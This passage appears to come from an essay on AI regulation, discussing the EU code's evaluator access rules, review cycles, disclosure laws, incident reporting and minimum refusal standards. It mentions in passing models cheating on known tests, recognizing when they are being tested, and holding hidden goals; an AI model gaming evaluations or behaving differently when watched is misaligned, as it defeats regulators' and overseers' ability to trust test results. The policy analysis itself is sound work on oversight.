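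Regulators can make that kind of cheating harder by using tests the company hasn't seen. The EU code also requires developers to give independent evaluators free access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards and, where available, its written reasoning. This requirement doesn't apply if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. These measures help less if a model can recognize that someone is testing it.

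Rules can also change, as the Montreal Protocol's did. The EU code's drafters recommended reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. But AI can change a lot in two years, as the effect of reasoning models on safety training shows.

Laws that require only disclosure don't name a technique, so they avoid locking one in but put less pressure on companies. They can still improve later rules. If companies had to report more incidents like the Hugging Face hack, regulators would learn which faults occur outside tests and which safeguards failed.

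The objection is therefore strong against a law that requires a particular alignment technique, but much weaker against a law that requires testing, access for inspectors and incident reports. It is also weaker against a law that requires some safeguards against misuse. Inspectors can ask a model for help with a weapon and see whether it refuses, so a law could set a useful minimum standard for refusals long before anyone knows how to set one for hidden goals.
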